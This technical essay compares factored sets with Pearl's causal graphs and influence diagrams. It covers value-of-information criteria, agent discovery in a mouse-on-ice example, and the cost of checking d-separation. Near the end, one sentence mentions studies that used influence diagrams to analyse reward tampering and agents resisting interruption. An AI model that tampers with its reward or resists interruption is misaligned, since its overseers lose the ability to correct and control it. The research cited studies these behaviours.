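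The criterion is correct if the utility can be any function of the decision and the outcome, although the proof isn't in any of these papers. We already know that Y is useless if it is orthogonal to W. Suppose Y isn't orthogonal to W for some observation o and decision d. By the fundamental theorem, some distribution makes Y and W dependent in that case. For example, an outcome w might have a probability of 60% for one value of Y and 30% for another. Let d mean accepting a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if w happens, and give every other decision a utility of 0. The agent should accept the bet for the first value of Y and refuse it for the second, so seeing Y has value.

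Everitt and colleagues' proof for diagrams is more complicated because a decision may affect the utility only through other nodes, in which case we can't freely choose the utility of each decision. A similar difficulty arises in a factored set if the utility is a fixed partition, because we can then choose only the factors' probabilities and the number assigned to each value of the utility.

The proposed criterion fails if the commuter's utility depends only on whether she gets wet. She should always carry the umbrella if she prefers to stay dry, and never carry it if she prefers to get wet. Seeing the weather is worthless to her in both cases, whatever the chance of rain. But the weather isn't orthogonal to whether she gets wet, conditional on her leaving the umbrella at home.

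No rule based only on histories given the decision could fix this. Suppose the weather can be dry, drizzle or storm, and the umbrella keeps her dry in drizzle but not in a storm. Whether she gets wet depends on the weather whatever she decides, so its history given either decision consists of the weather. Seeing the weather is still worthless, because taking the umbrella never makes her wetter. Now suppose she instead bets on whether there will be any rain. The history of whether she wins, given either bet, also consists of the weather, but here seeing the weather is very useful.

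A better criterion would have to compare the outcomes of different decisions in the same weather. Factored sets can supply this comparison, since we can change the decision and leave the other factors alone. It is an open question whether such a criterion can be both sound and complete for every partition that might serve as the utility. To prove completeness, one would have to find suitable probabilities and utilities whenever the criterion permits value. With several decisions, one would also have to deal with observations that are useful only together.

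### Choosing variables for agent discovery

Kenton and colleagues' experiments can't begin until someone has chosen the variables. Rohin Shah describes this as a general limit of Pearl's models, which take the features of the world as given. Shah finds factored sets attractive mainly because they offer a way to reason about different choices of features.

Not every choice of variables would work in these experiments. Algorithm 1 tests for an arrow by varying one variable while holding all the others fixed. Suppose the variables for the mouse on ice include which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it slipped to the opposite side. Any two of these determine the third, so nobody can vary one and hold the other two fixed. The factors of a factored set never have this problem, because every combination of their values is a possible outcome. A good factorization would therefore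 be a natural source of variables to experiment on.

Factored sets could also find some arrows between mechanisms without any experiments. Suppose nobody intervenes on the mouse, but conditions vary from day to day. On 70% of days the ice is normal, and on the rest the mouse usually slides to the side opposite the one it chose. On 80% of days, independently of the ice, the cheese is usually on the right, and on the rest it is usually on the left. Each morning the mouse learns whether the ice is normal and which side the cheese is usually on that day. It chooses right if the ice is normal and the cheese is usually on the right, or if neither is true. Otherwise it chooses left.

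The mouse's policy is thus an XOR of the two conditions, with the same probabilities as the bits in the telegraph example. The ice and the cheese's placement are independent of each other, but neither is independent of the policy. Garrabrant's method therefore puts both before the policy, which matches the arrows Kenton and colleagues found by intervening.

But the method doesn't show that the mouse is an agent, because a machine wired to compute the same XOR would produce the same data. To tell the two apart, the experimenter still has to stop the choice from affecting the mouse's position and see whether the policy stops responding to the cheese's location. The inference would also fail if the ice were normal on exactly half the days, because of the usual problem with fair bits.

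### What the extra detail costs

Checking d-separation is fast even in large graphs. Geiger and colleagues' method first marks every node that is in the conditioning set or has a descendant there. It then searches outwards from one variable, using the marks to check immediately whether the search may pass from one arrow to the next. The running time is proportional to the number of arrows, and a single search finds every node that the conditioning set d-separates from the starting variable.

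An earlier method, by Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues, removes irrelevant nodes and joins the parents of common children before it looks for a path. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes for a single question, and with the cube to find all the separated nodes. Ignoring constant factors, finding them all in a graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 arrows could take a billion steps, compared with 3,000 for Geiger and colleagues' method.

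*Bayes-Ball* is faster still when most of the graph is irrelevant, because the ball never visits the irrelevant parts. It also takes linear time for influence diagrams, where the best earlier method took linear time for each decision. Newer algorithms build on it. For example, *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2022) uses it to help estimate an effect through an intermediate variable when there are hidden common causes.

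Factored sets can be far more expensive. If a node has ten two-valued parents, and so 1,024 factors of its own, and the parents have no parents themselves, the set has 2^1034 elements, or more than 10^311, so no computer could list them. (An ordinary probability table for this node also has 1,024 rows, but we can check d-separation without looking at any of them.)

Much of this size comes from allowing the node to respond to its parents in any way. If the node is 1 exactly when at least one parent is 1, it needs no factors of its own, so ten factors and 1,024 elements are enough.

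Even with a compact description, finding a history can be hard. Suppose a variable is 1 when a logical formula is true and a switch is on, and 0 otherwise. The switch is in the variable's history exactly when some setting of the other factors makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Checking d-separation avoids this difficulty because it ignores the functions that determine the variables.

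### Work that connects the two

Garrabrant and colleagues cite *Agent Incentives* and *Discovering Agents* in the conclusion of their 2024 paper as work on systems whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences. They suggest that a theory of causation across levels of abstraction may help us understand such systems. But their paper doesn't build on this research. It includes no decisions or utilities and proves nothing about incentives. They also hope to apply their ideas to interpreting neural networks, but leave this for later.

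Category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, might also let results pass between formalisms. Fritz and Klingler, in *The d-Separation Criterion in Categorical Probability*, draw a causal model as a wiring diagram in which wires are variables and boxes are mechanisms. To check whether two variables are d-separated, we discard the variables we're neither comparing nor conditioning on, cut the wires we condition on, and see whether the two are still connected. In the prison graph, discarding rearrest and cutting participation disconnects motivation from social skills. If we condition on rearrest as well, its box stays in place and connects them. A single proof covers discrete, normally distributed and more general continuous variables.

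The wiring diagrams can also use the same box in several places, which an ordinary causal graph can't express. That could suit Garrabrant's example of two calculators that run the same program. But Fritz and Klingler's main theorem excludes diagrams with repeated boxes or hidden variables. They hope it can be extended to causal models where ordinary d-separation doesn't apply. Garrabrant said in his first talk on factored sets that a better version might have used category theory, and several readers tried to write one. But a categorical definition of partitions and factorizations is still far from a common theory of independence.

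The evidence on uptake is thin but favours graphs. Shachter reports that Microsoft and another company had built *Bayes-Ball* into their software before he published it. Everitt and colleagues mention an open-source Python package for causal influence diagrams, and list studies that used the diagrams to analyse reward tampering and whether agents resist interruption. By contrast, Rohin Shah wrote in 2021 that most of the work that had motivated factored sets, on learned features and on agents that are part of their environment, remained to be done.

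One reader of Garrabrant's talk wrote that, after thinking about factored sets for a year or two, they kept returning to Pearl's graphs and influence diagrams. The reader wasn't sure why, but suspected that a dislike of combinatorics was partly responsible. This is one person's experience and may reflect the presentation more than the theory. Garrabrant thought that someone writing for researchers who learn graphs from data should perhaps start with graphs and then discard them. In his view, graphs seem natural mainly for comparing the theory with Pearl's, and stop being useful when working within it.
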